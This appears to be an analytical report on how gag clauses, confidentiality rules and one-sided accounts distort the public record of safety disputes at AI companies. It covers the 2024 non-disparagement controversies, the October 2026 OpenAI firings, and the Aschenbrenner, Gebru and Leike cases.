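In July 2024 it emerged that Anthropic had also used concealed non-disparagement clauses. In *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, Nanda wrote that he had signed one when he left in 2022 after six months at the company. He received cash for signing and had no equity at risk. Anthropic also paid for an independent lawyer to advise him.

The agreement barred both sides from making disparaging or untrue remarks about each other. They also had to keep secret its existence, its terms and the circumstances that led to the end of his work there, which covers even uncritical explanations of why he left. The non-disparagement clause made exceptions for whistleblowing that UK employment law protects and for reports to regulators and the police, but not for talking to a journalist about a safety dispute.

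Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. According to AIWI, Anthropic began removing the terms on 1 June 2024. McCandlish said that anyone who had signed was now free to say so, but that Anthropic would still honor its obligations, such as those in mutual agreements. Nanda's clause was mutual, and Anthropic released him from it when he asked.

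Once he was free to speak, Nanda wrote that he didn't have anything "too disparaging to say" and was broadly a fan of Anthropic. His biggest criticism was that it might be speeding up the race to build more capable models. His case is a reason not to assume that everyone with a non-disparagement clause is hiding a grievance. The secrecy also hurt Anthropic, because if Nanda had published the same praise a month earlier, a reader who later learned of the clause could reasonably have wondered whether he had left something out.

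### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, except to the companies that might be failing to address them. They asked the companies to stop banning criticism over risks and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organization. They also asked them to support a culture of open criticism and not to retaliate against employees who went public after other routes had failed.

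| Signatories | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Current OpenAI staff | 0 | 4 |
| Former OpenAI staff | 5 | 2 |
| Current Google DeepMind staff | 1 | 0 |
| Former Google DeepMind staff | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 6 |

All four current OpenAI employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter withheld their names. They had the most recent knowledge of the company, but readers could check the least about them. Two former OpenAI employees also stayed anonymous, 12 days after the company announced it was releasing former employees from non-disparagement agreements. Nanda, the only current DeepMind employee to sign, was still bound by a secret agreement with Anthropic.

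Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the accusations in the letter thin. Kokotajlo had made one specific complaint in a New York Times article that day. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer noted that the signatories' agreements might have prevented them from giving more details. They may also have had few details to give. A reader can't tell which explanation is right from the letter alone, because the signatories would have written much the same thing in either case.

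Some people inside the companies also defend confidentiality. Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, argued that safety work depends on colleagues trusting each other to keep confidences, and called the letter "a massive crack in that foundation." If he is right, leaks could make people more guarded in internal meetings and less likely to raise objections there. The signatories accepted part of this argument, agreeing that companies should be able to protect trade secrets and that employees should first use an adequate anonymous channel where one exists.

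### The complaint to the SEC

In June 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements, and they followed up with a letter on 1 July. According to Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs*, they alleged that staff had to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also alleged that the agreements made staff give up any reward the government might pay for a tip.

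Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* reported that the whistleblowers' law firm relied on the Dodd-Frank Act, including SEC Rule 21F-17. That rule forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities law violation, including by enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement.

The rule covers only some safety disputes. A researcher who thinks OpenAI misled investors about its safety tests could use it, but one who thinks a model needs another month of testing probably couldn't. It also protects conversations with the SEC but not with reporters, so even a complete victory for the whistleblowers might have sent more information to the regulator without adding any cases to the public record.

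The Washington Post reported in *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* that the SEC had responded to the complaint, according to a lawyer for the whistleblowers, but the newspaper couldn't determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. AIWI knows of no publicly disclosed SEC action since. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August that the agreements might be stifling employees' protected disclosures. In May 2025 he introduced a federal bill that would make such restrictions unenforceable against people who report AI risks in good faith. California's SB 53, signed into law in September 2025, includes whistleblower protections.

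### Did former staff say more after the release?

More former employees seem to have criticized OpenAI under their own names in the weeks after the release than in the months before it. Five did so in the June letter, and Saunders testified to the US Senate in September. Carroll Wainwright, who left in June after OpenAI promised to drop the clause, said publicly that his faith in the company's nonprofit structure had "significantly waned."

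But the best-known criticism came before the release. Kokotajlo explained his resignation in April, and Leike published his complaint about "shiny products" on 17 May, six days before the release. Saunders is a better example of what the release might have changed, since he had signed an agreement and spoke after the release, though even he didn't trust it to protect his equity.

Other events that May also gave people reasons to speak. OpenAI had just disbanded Leike's team and was in a public argument with the actress Scarlett Johansson over a chatbot voice that resembled hers. Reporters were looking for former employees to interview. After Piper's articles, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig offered to represent Kokotajlo's group for free. The articles helped push OpenAI into the release, so the publicity could have caused both the release and the criticism that followed. Some of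 that criticism was about the exit agreements themselves and does not add to a count of overridden safety objections.

Comparing OpenAI with other AI companies would help show how much its release of former staff from these agreements increased public criticism. Suppose that former OpenAI staff made two critical statements per month before the release and eight per month afterwards, while former staff of other AI companies went from one to three. Criticism would have risen fourfold at OpenAI and threefold elsewhere, so the release could explain an increase of about a third at most, unless it also encouraged people at other companies to speak. No one seems to have published such a count, and Anthropic would be a poor comparison because it began removing its own clauses nine days after the release.

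### Asking people to say that they are free

Scholl's post proposed a way to find out who was still under OpenAI's terms, based on the *warrant canary*, a notice on a company's website saying that it has never received a secret government demand for customer data. If the company receives one, it removes the notice, and readers can infer why. Scholl asked former OpenAI staff who were not under a non-disparagement obligation to say so publicly, which would make the silence of the others more conspicuous.

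Only five of possibly 500 or more signatories had publicly reported a release when the post appeared. The others may still have been under the terms, or may never have seen the request. Some people in policy jobs avoid public comment on any AI company to look neutral. One former employee said OpenAI had released them from the ban on criticism but apparently not from the ban on mentioning the agreement, so announcing the release might have broken the agreement. This person asked for and got OpenAI's permission to talk about it.

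With so few replies, outsiders learn little from the silence. Suppose 500 people signed and five announced their release. Outsiders would see the same five announcements whether OpenAI had released 400 of the signers or only 50, but 80 percent of the silent people would be free to speak in the first case and 9 percent in the second.

Asking specific people worked better. The post named several former employees in AI policy or safety evaluation whose status was unconfirmed. Three people replied that they had never signed, a fourth replied that OpenAI had recently released her, and their names were removed from the post. A researcher could learn more from the people who didn't answer by writing privately to every former employee and recording who had received the question.

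### What happened when states narrowed these agreements

Better evidence about gag clauses comes from outside the AI industry. Laws that took effect from 2019 onward in California, New Jersey and Illinois stopped employers from using nondisclosure agreements to conceal illegal conduct at work. In *Nondisclosure agreements and externalities from silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr studied what workers then wrote on Glassdoor, an employer-review website.

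The three economists used millions of reviews to test whether reviews changed more after the laws in industries where nondisclosure agreements were more common, as they should have if the agreements had been keeping people quiet. A simple comparison of reviews before and after the laws would have been misleading because the #MeToo movement, in which many people spoke publicly about sexual harassment, had prompted lawmakers to act and had probably also made workers more willing to complain. Comparing criticism before and after OpenAI's release has the same weakness.

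Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) reports that the average employer's rating fell by about 6 percent, which would take a company from 3.5 stars out of five to about 3.3. Mentions of harassment rose by 24 percent. Reviewers wrote about 8 percent more about an employer's drawbacks, but no more about its good points. Workers also became less likely to conceal details about themselves.

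The fall in employer ratings fits the idea that nondisclosure and non-disparagement agreements hide bad news more than good news. Ratings fell most among employers that already had low ratings, which suggests that the agreements had helped the worst employers most. If the same is true of AI companies, these agreements make the company that overrides the most objections look more like its rivals.

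The results don't give analysts a number they could apply to OpenAI. The laws concerned illegal conduct such as harassment and wage theft, while overriding a safety objection is usually legal. The laws also strengthened protection against retaliation, according to a working-paper version by Sockin and colleagues, so the change in reviews can't be attributed to the narrower agreements alone. A Glassdoor reviewer is one of many anonymous workers, whereas someone describing a meeting where leaders overruled a safety team might be one of only a dozen people who attended. A rating is an opinion of an employer, so a 6 percent fall can't be converted into a number of hidden disputes.

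*Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found that press articles about companies became more numerous and more negative after states weakened nondisclosure agreements that covered misconduct. The increase was concentrated among companies with large workforces and high media visibility. A similar law for AI safety might therefore reveal more about OpenAI than about a small company that reporters rarely cover, and a reader could mistake this difference in coverage for a difference in how the two companies treat their staff.

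Employers may also behave differently when workers can talk. *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, early draft) found that workplace safety and other working conditions improved after states limited these agreements. If AI leaders likewise accepted more objections once they expected publicity, they would override fewer, but each override would be more likely to become public. The number reported in the press could therefore rise or fall.

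### What still keeps people quiet in late 2026

Jacob Coxon, David Robinson and Shaya Zarkesh all publicly criticized their former employers in the autumn of 2026, so people can now leave these companies and criticize them harshly. Their accounts lack detail, which may mean that their complaints were general, but could also mean that they were free to criticize the companies but not to reveal confidential information.

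Saunders and Kokotajlo told TIME in 2024 that broad confidentiality agreements made it risky to speak even without a non-disparagement clause. Some companies have since promised exceptions. AIWI reports that the January 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 for stating explicitly that its agreements can't prevent safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google each got 7. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba got zero because they had not disclosed any such protection, which doesn't prove that their agreements forbid whistleblowing. A promise to permit whistleblowing may cover only reports to a regulator or a company hotline, which don't enter the public record.

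Unsold equity gives people another reason for caution. In 2024, OpenAI's documents gave the company complete discretion over who could take part in a tender offer. A spokesperson told Piper that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked and that OpenAI didn't expect this to change, but this was not a binding commitment. A company has less control over who can sell once its shares trade publicly, as Anthropic's have since November 2026, but former staff who still hold shares may hesitate to say something that could lower the price.

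Critics may also stay quiet to protect their careers. The former OpenAI employee with ties to METR listed informal ways a company can punish a critic without relying on a contract, such as showing less interest in joint research or making life harder for the critic's friends who still work there. But several people who signed the 2024 letter have done well in the field. AIWI notes that Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind and that Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, another former OpenAI employee, now work at Anthropic. They may have signed partly because they were confident of finding work, so their success offers limited reassurance to a junior researcher.

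Some people stay quiet because they can't afford to find out what their contract permits. OpenAI's old exit agreement made anyone who broke it liable for all the damages the company might suffer. The METR-linked commenter later learned from legal advice that the agreement was probably unenforceable, but a former employee needs a lawyer to find that out and might need to win a lawsuit to prove it.

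### Which way the record leans

News coverage raises the apparent override rate, while gag clauses lower it. In the earlier example, overrides were ten times as visible as accommodations, so a true rate of 30 percent looked like 81 percent. If a non-disparagement clause keeps four out of five of those overrides from becoming public, overrides are only twice as visible as accommodations, and the apparent rate falls to 46 percent.

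Confidentiality may hide accommodations more thoroughly than overrides, even though it covers both. When leaders release a model despite an objection, a critic can discuss the public model's faults without revealing any secrets, but when they drop a plan in response to an objection, nobody can describe what happened without disclosing that the plan existed. If confidentiality hides half of all overrides and nine-tenths of accommodations, the ratio of visible overrides to visible accommodations rises fivefold. In the case where a non-disparagement clause had reduced the observed share of overrides to 46 percent, adding this confidentiality rule would bring it back up to 81 percent.

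Companies can also waive confidentiality for themselves and announce the accommodations that make them look good, which would again lower the share of overrides in the public record. The net bias therefore depends on what fraction of overrides and what fraction of accommodations become public, and outsiders know neither. A random audit of internal records could estimate both fractions if the auditor also checked which objections had become public.

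## Disputes known mainly from one side

Even when former employees are free to talk, readers often get a long account of a dispute from one side and a very short reply from the other. Someone who resigns can describe months of argument and explain why she gave up, while the company says only that it takes safety seriously and keeps personnel matters private. When a company dismisses someone, the employee can be the one at a disadvantage, because the company alleges misconduct without giving particulars and the employee has to deny an unspecified accusation.

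In several of the best-known disputes, an analyst has only one party's word for what someone objected to or how leaders responded.

### What each side has to gain

People who leave a company have to explain why to friends and future employers. A disagreement over principle sounds better than a poor review or a quarrel with a manager, though it may be the true reason. Confidentiality rules also encourage this explanation, because they leave people freer to discuss their motives than the company's decisions.

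Some former employees also suggest why their colleagues left. Daniel Kokotajlo told Goldman in 2024 that he couldn't explain every resignation among OpenAI's safety staff, but he suspected that the others shared his belief that the company was fairly close to building artificial general intelligence and wasn't ready for it. His guess has some value because he had worked with them, but recording it as their testimony would count one witness several times.

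A company takes a risk whenever it gives a specific reason for a dismissal. The former employee can rebut it, a lawyer can use it in a claim for defamation or wrongful dismissal, and a description of a leak may repeat the leaked secret. thezvi, who is generally skeptical of OpenAI, accepts that a company with good grounds may have legal, ethical and practical reasons not to publish them. A company with bad grounds would also keep quiet, so silence doesn't help readers judge whether the grounds were good.

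Reporters depend on people who are willing to talk, and a dismissed researcher with names and dates offers a better story than a press officer. Because of deadlines, an article may also run before the company replies. Goldman's article first appeared without a reply from OpenAI, and the magazine added a general statement from the company the next day.

Politicians can label a case even sooner. On the day news of the October 2026 firings broke, before either side had given details, Representative Greg Casar said, "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers," according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by the end of the month, twenty House Democrats had asked Sam Altman to protect OpenAI whistleblowers. The label does not fit well with the researchers' own account that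 they had passed no secrets to outsiders.

### The October 2026 firings

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. Before they joined, Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper, with Wang among the co-authors, about a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes while solving a problem. They argued that companies should preserve people's ability to read these notes. In the summer of 2026, according to the Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, workers at several AI companies were discussing new models that could reason for longer while writing less down.

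Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he had OpenAI's permission when he shared a version without company secrets with Greenblatt.

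On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused." Within weeks OpenAI told staff that it was investigating a leak. Its security team questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. About a week later, on 1 October, OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

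The three describe different reasons. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face hack. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, which he said was his job. He also told the Journal that OpenAI complained of "unsanctioned channels." These may be the same complaint, since Korbak wrote to Greenblatt, whom METR had hired for the inquiry, on Signal as well as on OpenAI's own system.

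Balesni said OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations," according to KJZZ. Wang said the reason she heard was her repeated access to an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting work and later asked the IT department to remove it, according to UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*. She said she then opened one sensitive message by mistake and told the executive.

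OpenAI added to its public explanation without making it much more specific. On 1 October the company said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures, as quoted in Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). After they published a letter disputing this, OpenAI said it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter," according to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). It told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies they had broken.

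| Matter | The three researchers | OpenAI | What both accept | What no outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the firings | OpenAI used a pretext to punish safety advocacy or work with outside groups | They broke rules on sensitive information; raising concerns played no part | OpenAI fired all three after an internal investigation | How leaders reached the decision |
| Signal | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice | Signal wasn't approved, but using it wasn't the sole reason | Korbak and Balesni used it | What the deleted messages contained |
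| Contact with outside groups | Leaders knew about it, and nobody shared secrets | Sensitive information left approved procedures | OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR | Which information, if any, the three mishandled |
| Executive's email | Wang opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not a problem | Wang could open the inbox | What OpenAI objected to |
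| Leak to The Information | None of the three was the source | It suspected them of passing design details to Greenblatt, who denies leaking | OpenAI investigated a suspected leak | Who the source was |
| Further breach of trust | They have had no written explanation | It was significant | Nothing | Whether it happened |
| Recommendations in the letter | Admit outside assessors, keep models' reasoning readable, allow open discussion | It "strongly" agrees | The aims | Whether OpenAI will act on them |

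The allegation of a further breach is the hardest for the researchers to answer, because they could deny every act they can think of and OpenAI could still say it meant something else. Balesni invited the company to write to the three directly if it had specific concerns, and predicted that it wouldn't. OpenAI said it generally keeps individual employment matters private. This policy protects most employees, but these three had already published what OpenAI told them. If they formally agreed to let the company publish its findings, privacy would be a weaker reason to withhold the findings, though OpenAI could still be protecting trade secrets or preparing for a lawsuit.

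### Retaliation, misconduct or a bad investigation

Korbak believes OpenAI fired him for his warnings about monitoring AI agents, according to The Indian Express. He is a good witness to what OpenAI told him, but he wasn't part of the decision, so his view of the motive is an inference. OpenAI's leaders know their motives but would have a lot to lose by admitting to retaliation.

The leak inquiry seems to have been real. OpenAI announced it to staff, and its security team also questioned other people. Free Press Journal notes that the firings came weeks after the arrest of a man accused of bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI, so leaders had reason to worry about secrets getting out.

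A real inquiry can still reach the wrong answer, or give leaders an excuse to remove people they already wanted gone. In a later post on X, Balesni wrote that part of him wished the explanation was a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep. If that was the explanation, the three could be innocent of any leak, and OpenAI's leaders could still sincerely believe they had not punished anyone for raising concerns. News reports that set one side's claim against the other's tend to omit this possibility.

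All three had objected on safety grounds before OpenAI fired them, but that is weaker evidence of retaliation than it looks, because safety researchers raise concerns as part of their work. If nine in ten of them raise concerns in a given year, then about nine in ten of those fired for unrelated misconduct will have raised concerns too.

A comparison with other employees would be more informative. If dozens of people at OpenAI used disappearing messages for work and kept their jobs, the complaint about Signal would look like a pretext. An investigator could start with employees whom the security team questioned but OpenAI didn't fire. They may have done nothing similar, or they may have done the same things but been less outspoken.

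Outsiders could check other parts of the story without learning any secrets. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes the three as writing that they had dealt with outside parties "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite." Any of those directors or executives could confirm or deny this. There may be a written message giving Balesni's permission to talk to Greenblatt. METR would know whether Korbak's messages to it were unusual, but it declined to comment to NPR on the firings. It also needs OpenAI's cooperation for future work, so its silence is no more informative than the company's.

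### The access that Korbak argued for

The firings also exposed an earlier dispute in which OpenAI seems to have given some ground. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI agreed to work with METR, but people inside the company disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from viewing OpenAI's intellectual property, the company told the Journal. Korbak said he had raised concerns internally that METR wouldn't get enough access. OpenAI eventually allowed a limited inquiry and named Korbak to the team working with METR. Geo News reports that METR and Redwood Research had access to OpenAI's offices for six days.

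This looks like a partial accommodation, since Korbak wanted wider access and METR got some, but apparently less than he wanted. No published account shows that his argument changed the terms. OpenAI might have settled on the same six days without him, and Greenblatt had also called publicly for an investigation. Since nobody has published exactly what Korbak asked for, outsiders can't tell whether he got most of it or very little.

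Leaders evidently didn't regard his concern as disloyal at the time, since they made him METR's main technical contact. The researchers' letter supports this impression. They wrote that until the firings they could disagree openly and that OpenAI encouraged them to draw on independent safety organizations. Because they had strong reason to portray the company badly, their praise for its earlier culture deserves more weight than similar praise from OpenAI. Before his dismissal, Korbak had also posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does," and very happy to be allowed to say so.

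Without the firings, outsiders would probably never have heard about Korbak's argument. They would have known that METR had carried out an inquiry, which its authors called "brief," but not that an employee had pressed for more.

Some concessions may become public only because the person who won them later falls out with the company. Even then, the account is likely to be incomplete. If leaders had resolved seven of a dismissed researcher's ten objections, a reporter asking about the dismissal would mostly hear about the other three.

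OpenAI probably partly accommodated the objection about METR's access. The outcome of the objection to less readable model designs is unknown, because OpenAI endorses the principle behind it and disputes the press account of Astra. The most heavily reported internal dispute of the autumn therefore includes no confirmed case of OpenAI overriding an objection, regardless of why the three lost their jobs.

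### Aschenbrenner and the document he shared

Two and a half years earlier, OpenAI had fired another safety researcher over an alleged leak. In April 2024, Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* named Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, but said it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. For about two months, readers knew little more than the accusation.

Aschenbrenner gave his version in a podcast interview that June. thezvi's *OpenAI #8* introduced it as the details of the firing, "at least according to Leopold." Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and shared it with board members after a security incident. He said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after checking it for sensitive material. He also said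 OpenAI had told him that the memo was a major reason it fired him instead of giving him a warning.

OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns Leopold Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his departure. The newspaper also reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023. The breach makes Aschenbrenner's worry about security look more reasonable, but it isn't evidence about why he lost his job. Pavel Izmailov does not seem to have published an account comparable to Aschenbrenner's, so the public record of his case still consists mostly of the accusation that he leaked information.

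In both Aschenbrenner's case and the October 2026 case, a safety researcher says he removed or checked for secrets before showing a document to outsiders. OpenAI may use its confidentiality rules to get rid of critics. Safety researchers may also break those rules more often than other staff because they share work outside the company more often. thezvi suggests that the earlier case might have influenced how OpenAI handled the later one. Aschenbrenner says the company told him exactly which action got him fired, and publishing this made OpenAI look worse. If OpenAI learned from that, it would give fewer details the next time.

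### Gebru and the meaning of "resign"

Before Timnit Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020, the company told her to withdraw a paper she had co-written on the risks of large language models, or to remove the names of Google employees from it. She replied with a list of conditions and said that if Google couldn't meet them, she would agree on a date to leave.

Google refused Gebru's conditions. It told her that it was accepting her resignation immediately, and cited an email she had sent to colleagues as the reason for not waiting. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, told staff that she had resigned. Gebru said that Google had fired her.

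Gebru and Google agree on most of what happened, and Gebru published Google's reply. They disagree about whether to call it a resignation. Gebru threatened to leave on a date still to be settled, which was not quite a resignation but was an offer Google could accept. An analyst can avoid choosing a label by stating that Gebru set conditions for staying, and that Google refused them and ended her employment that day.

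Gebru objected to Google's order to withdraw a paper about the dangers of language models, and Google refused to meet her conditions. An analyst who treats the order as a safety matter should count the dispute as an override, whether or not she resigned. Whether the override was reasonable depends partly on the quality of the paper, which Dean said had ignored relevant research.

### Leike and the promised computing power

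Jan Leike's complaint in May 2024 is easier to check, because it concerned a resource that OpenAI had promised in public. In July 2023 the company announced that it would give Leike's team, Superalignment, 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years. When Leike resigned, he wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute."

Within days, other people supported Leike. TechCrunch, citing a person from the team, reported that OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised computing power. *Fortune* then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never kept the promise and had repeatedly turned down requests for chips. Altman replied publicly to Leike that OpenAI had "a lot more to do," and did not dispute the point about computing power.

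The reports in *Fortune* and TechCrunch are much better evidence than Leike's word alone, but their sources were anonymous and may not be independent. The team had about 20 members, so TechCrunch's source may have been one of *Fortune*'s, and some of the sources may have learned about the refusals from Leike himself.

It is less certain that OpenAI broke its promise than that it refused requests. Transformer described the commitment as 20 percent of the company's total computing power. OpenAI's announcement covered only the computing power it had secured by July 2023, which was less than its total as it kept buying chips. The announcement also did not explain how OpenAI would spread the commitment over four years. If OpenAI meant to divide a fixed total equally among those years, the team should have received about a quarter of it in the first year, so a share well below 20 percent could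 have been on schedule. The promise became even harder to measure when OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months and said it would integrate the group into its wider research.

Of the four cases, Leike's has the best-supported safety overrides. A team asked for resources it considered necessary for safety, and several people say leaders repeatedly refused. But nobody has published how many requests the team made or how many of them leaders granted, so anyone counting the overrides could record only "at least two".

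### Ranking the claims

These cases become easier to compare when an analyst grades each claim separately and doesn't try to decide which party is more trustworthy overall. Four grades are enough:

- *Uncontested*: both sides make the claim, or neither denies it after being asked.
- *Documented*: a record made at the time supports the claim, and outsiders can read it.
- *Independently corroborated*: people who didn't learn of the matter from either party, or from each other, confirm it.
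- *Asserted by one party*: the claim rests on the word of someone with a stake in the dispute.

| Case | Claim | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | OpenAI fired the three after an investigation | Uncontested | Both sides say so |
| October 2026 | The three mishandled sensitive information | Asserted by one party | OpenAI has not identified the information |
| October 2026 | OpenAI fired them for their safety work | Asserted by one party | The researchers infer the motive |
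| October 2026 | Korbak argued for wider METR access | Asserted by one party, with some support | Unnamed people described friction over METR's role |
| Aschenbrenner | His security memo contributed to his firing | Asserted by one party | OpenAI denies it |
| Gebru | Google ended her employment immediately | Documented | Google's reply, which she published |
| Leike | OpenAI promised the team computing power | Documented | OpenAI's 2023 announcement |
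| Leike | Leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests | Independently corroborated, with some doubt | Several anonymous sources, who may overlap |

A document raises a claim's grade only if it supports the claim itself. Korbak's post on X and OpenAI's statement prove that he and the company gave different accounts of his firing, but neither raises the grade of what its author alleges. The press coverage doesn't either, since most of it drew on the same letter, posts and company statements.

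The order of the grades has exceptions. Two parties can agree on something false, as when a settlement requires both to describe a dismissal as a friendly parting. A genuine document can be selective, especially if the person who published it chose which messages to include. One party's statement can also be quite strong evidence when it goes against that party's interest. Examples are Aschenbrenner's admission that he sent a document to outsiders and OpenAI's remark that Signal wasn't the "sole" reason for the firings, which implies that it was one of the reasons.

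Grades also change. If OpenAI published the policy and date of Wang's alleged violation, she could respond, and the claim would either get a higher grade or be discredited. Analysts should therefore record the date of each grade along with its basis.

### Testing OpenAI's universal denial

A single proven case would refute OpenAI's public claim of 9 October that it had never terminated anyone for raising concerns. Two days earlier, a research leader had made a weaker claim in a memo to staff: "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." Readers could take this as a description of company policy, which could still hold even if one bad manager had violated it.

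None of the OpenAI cases here refutes the public claim. Leike resigned, and the allegations about why OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and the three researchers have the lowest grade. Having several such allegations doesn't prove any of them.

Disputes known mainly from one side can still make it harder to believe a denial that OpenAI has ever fired anyone for raising concerns. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner for that reason, and a 30 percent chance that it fired someone else for that reason in October 2026. If the two cases are independent, the chance that at least one firing was for raising concerns is 51 percent (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). The observer would then think the denial slightly more likely false than true, even without being able to name a case that disproves it.

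Counting Korbak, Balesni and Wang separately would raise the figure to 76 percent, but their firings were a single event. The 2024 and 2026 firings also aren't fully independent, because someone who learned that OpenAI had treated Aschenbrenner fairly would probably trust it more about the October firings. The more closely the two judgments depend on each other, the closer the combined chance falls to 30 percent. The 30 percent is only an assumption, and a reader who starts at 5 percent would get a combined chance of at most about 10 percent.

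OpenAI's wording also doesn't rule out that criticism contributed to a departure. A company can push employees out without terminating them, by taking away their work or by accepting a resignation the employee doesn't think they offered, as Gebru says Google did. Leaders may also have several motives. If they would have only warned an agreeable employee for using Signal but fired a persistent critic for it, they could truthfully cite the rule he broke, even though his criticism decided the outcome.

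Proof would probably have to come from inside the company. Aschenbrenner's case is the clearest example, because he describes a specific conversation in which OpenAI linked his memo to the decision to fire him. A note written at the time by the person who spoke for OpenAI could be enough to refute the company's denial of that link.

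## Court evidence, outside investigations and required reports

Some internal records reach the public even though neither side in a dispute chose to release them. A court can order a company to hand over its emails, outside investigators can ask to see its files, and a law can require it to report to officials. These records should have less of the bias that arises when people choose whether to speak. But someone still decides which events are worth a lawsuit, which files investigators may open and what a required report must contain.

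### Safety reviews in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued the company, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, accusing them of betraying its nonprofit mission. The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that the evidence included hundreds of pages of private emails, text messages and meeting notes, as well as Brockman's diaries.

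Safety reviews came up mainly because Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman was untrustworthy. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) lists former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, Ilya Sutskever and former board member Helen Toner among the people whose testimony Musk's lawyers used against Altman.

Murati testified in a recorded deposition that Altman had misled her about whether a new model needed review by OpenAI's deployment safety board, which evaluated risky releases, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. The anonymous site TokenFeed, in *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety*, adds that Altman told her the legal department had cleared the model to skip the review. By TokenFeed's account, Murati contacted the general counsel, Jason Kwon, then made sure the board reviewed the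 model anyway.

If TokenFeed is right, Murati insisted on a safety review and got it. That resembles an accommodation, although she was a senior executive and may have enforced the rule herself. Outsiders learned about it years later because a lawyer wanted to prove that Altman had lied. If Altman had told her that the model needed a review, the same review would have happened and the lawyer would have had no reason to ask about it.

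### How testimony changed the story of Altman's dismissal

When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, it said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. After he returned, the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a short summary in March 2024 but not the underlying evidence. According to the summary, the dismissal followed a breakdown in trust and "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security."

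An analyst who relied on this summary would probably have removed the dismissal from a list of safety disputes. But two months later, Toner said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She said this had made it basically impossible for directors to know how well those processes were working.

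Both accounts can be true. The board may have fired Altman because it didn't trust him, and some of the statements it distrusted may have been about safety. Keach Hagey reported one example in her 2025 book *The Optimist*. Altman had told the board that a joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for proof, she found that the joint board had approved only one.

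Murati's testimony makes Toner's account more credible because Murati was not on the board and described a similar problem from inside the company. Tasha McCauley, another director who voted to fire Altman, testified about a "toxic culture" in which others copied his dishonesty, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She also described growing doubts that the nonprofit board had meaningful oversight of OpenAI's for-profit arm. Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* reports Toner's testimony that OpenAI gave safety less priority as it added a for-profit business.

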